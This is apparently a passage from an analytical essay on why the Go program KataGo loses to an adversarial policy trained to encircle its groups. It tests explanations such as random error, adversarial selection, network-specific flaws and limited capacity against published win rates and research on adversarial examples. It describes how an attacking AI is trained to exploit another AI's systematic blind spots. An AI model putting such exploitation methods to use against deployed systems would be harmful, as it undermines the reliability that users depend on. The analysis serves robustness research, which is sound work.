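A program that forecast a 99% chance of winning in every game against the adversary and lost 97.3% of them would have an average log loss of about 4.48, 80 times what it would expect if its forecasts were accurate. Chance can't produce that over a thousand games unless someone had selected only the games in which the forecast failed.

### A player who makes random mistakes

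Researchers who model human decisions have a standard way to describe a player who is sensible but error-prone. In the Boltzmann model, which *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the most popular stochastic model for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, the probability of an action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Q(a) is the value of the action, and β sets how rational the player is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the player chooses the best one more consistently. The player can still make mistakes, but those that lose a lot of value are much rarer than those that lose a little.

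Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and β is 5. If a move is 0.02 worse than the best move, the player chooses it about 90% as often. A move that turns a certain win into a certain loss is 2 worse, and the player chooses it about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the best move. Even if 200 moves lose and only one wins, the player chooses the winning move more than 99% of the time.

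No single β can produce both KataGo's normal strength and its failure to save rings. KataGo loses to the adversary about 97% of the time, and the model player misses the saving move that often only if β falls to about 0.9. At that value, if a move lowered its winning chance by ten percentage points, the player would still choose it more than 80% as often as the best move, and it would lose to any competent amateur.

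KataGo also gets many chances. In the game that Pelrine annotated, it had 58 turns from the start of the encirclement to the last chance to save the ring. If random variation had given it even a 5% chance per turn of protecting the ring, it would have failed to do so on all 58 turns only about 5% of the time. This somewhat overstates how easily random variation could have saved the ring, because one early move might not have been enough. More randomness might have helped, as checkpoint 39's unnecessary defensive moves seem to have done.

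The model can predict the blunder if Q is the value KataGo assigns to a move instead of the true value. If the network rates the ring as safe, leaving it undefended appears to lose nothing. But the systematic error is then in Q, and the randomness no longer explains the blunder.

People also make systematic errors. *Limited or Biased* (2022) models human investors and separates the random errors of people with limited abilities from the systematic deviations of people with biases. Laidlaw and Dragan show in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that the Boltzmann model fails when people's behaviour is systematically suboptimal, and that in some settings it predicts no better than a random baseline. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality can't account for all the ways humans fall short of the best choice.

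### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Training rewarded the adversary for finding positions that KataGo misjudges, so its games naturally contain many of them. Perhaps every strong program makes a few absurd errors at random, and a million training games were enough to find some.

Research on image classifiers gives this objection some support. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues for a version of it, that inputs designed to fool a classifier need no explanation beyond its ordinary errors on noisy images. Even classifiers trained on noisy images made many errors when random noise was added to most of the test images, and an attacker who looks for such errors will find them.

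The adversary beats KataGo from positions that never came up in its training, which is possible only if KataGo's errors have something in common that the adversary's network could learn. If KataGo instead badly misjudged one position in a million at random, the adversary's million training games, with perhaps 200 million positions, would have contained about 200 such errors. To exploit them later, the adversary would have to steer new games back to exactly the same positions, and it doesn't do that.

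*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary errors with adversarial ones on a controlled visual task. Ordinary errors mostly fell close to the true boundary between two classes, where people also find the choice hard. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious. Restricting the attack to realistic inputs removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were close calls.

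Go fits this comparison awkwardly because the adversary can reach only legal positions, but it can still steer the game far from anything common in self-play. An amateur can usually see how to save the rings that KataGo loses. By analogy with the image results, these positions behave more like inputs outside the network's experience than like hard cases within it. That would explain why the error is so crude. An unfamiliar type of position can produce a systematic error as easily as a familiar one.

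The objection does limit what we can infer from the win rate. The adversary favours whichever rings work best, so 97% is not an estimate of how often KataGo would misjudge a randomly chosen ring. Hand-built positions have less of this problem, but people may still keep adjusting a board until KataGo gets it wrong. Comparing the same board with the ring open and closed is safer, and a random sample of naturally occurring rings would be safer still.

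### Weaknesses that differ between networks

The networks don't seem to share exactly the same error, because an attack on one doesn't work equally well on the others. After Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic-adversary further against the May 2023 network, it won only 212 of 380 games against Latest (55.8%), down from 97.3%. Against a May 2023 network with a newer design, it won 51 of 400 (12.75%) at 4,096 visits. The earlier pass-adversary had also become specialised, with its win rate against checkpoint 127 falling to about 22% as it trained against Latest. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have unique vulnerabilities.

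One way to reconcile this with a shared bias is to split b(T) into a part shared by all the networks and a part specific to each. The specific part counts as variance in the textbook sense, which is measured across repeated training runs. But the network doesn't change during a game, so an opponent can exploit the specific part as reliably as the shared one. The differences between checkpoints are evidence against one identical flaw in every network, but they don't make any one network's errors random.

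Even after dropping to 55.8%, the adversary's win rate is high for a player that still plays terrible Go, since an ordinary player of its strength would win no games against Latest. The further training may have changed how the adversary builds rings more than which rings Latest misjudges. The published win rates can't separate these two effects, because the adversary has to lead Latest into the trap before the misjudgement matters.

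The same goes for the low transfer rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, since the adversary had never learned to lead either program into a ring. Both were also searching heavily, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF. But heavy search did not make Leela Zero safe, since Pelrine beat it at 100,000 visits per move.

### Rare shapes and limited capacity

A network has a limited number of parameters, and large rings in real danger are rare. Perhaps KataGo ignores them because its capacity is more useful for other positions. If so, the error would still be systematic, because the mistakes would be concentrated in positions with such rings.

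Training plausibly leaves this error in place because correcting it would barely reduce the average loss. Wu estimates that such rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even if the network forecast 99% and was wrong in every position of those games, its average loss over all games would rise by only 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046. That is less than a tenth of the 0.056 average loss of a well-calibrated 99% forecaster. A tiny improvement in ordinary positions would reduce the average loss more than correcting this error.

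KataGo's training gives extra weight to some unusual positions. It distributes about half of the total weight among positions in proportion to how far the search result differs from the policy head's prediction. If neither reflects the danger to a ring, the position gets no extra weight, so this remedy does little for the most persistent errors.

Size matters for very small networks. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, a six-block network released in April 2025 has too few layers to process the whole board at once, and may be unusually weak in capturing races and with very large groups. Latest has 40 blocks, so this limit probably doesn't apply to it.

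Training on ring positions gives more direct evidence that Latest had the capacity to learn about rings. When KataGo's developers added these positions to the training data, networks of several designs, including 40-block ones like Latest, got better at resisting the original attack at about the same rate for a given amount of data. Lack of capacity can't have prevented them from learning at least those rings. A rule that covers every ring may need more capacity, since new variants of the attack kept working. The victim from the nine rounds of attack and defence was also about 107 Elo weaker than Latest in ordinary play. Learning about rings may have weakened it, or the drop may just be a side effect of the extra training.

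In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained programs by self-play on two simpler games whose correct moves are known exactly: Connect Four and Chomp, in which players eat squares of a chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned one. The programs played well but not always perfectly. They improved greatly when they were also trained on correct moves from an exact solver, and on a 10-by-11 Chomp board the program matched the solver throughout its test games. At least on that board, better training data corrected mistakes that remained after self-play.

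Limited capacity also doesn't explain why KataGo is so confident. A network that had learned nothing about rings could still have learned to be unsure about them, since a 50% forecast has a log loss of only 0.69 when it is wrong. Self-play probably taught it to be confident instead. Because both sides had the same blind spot, the owner of a large ring usually kept it, so confident forecasts may even have been well calibrated for those games. The adversary then produced a different mix of games, in which most of the rings were going to be captured.
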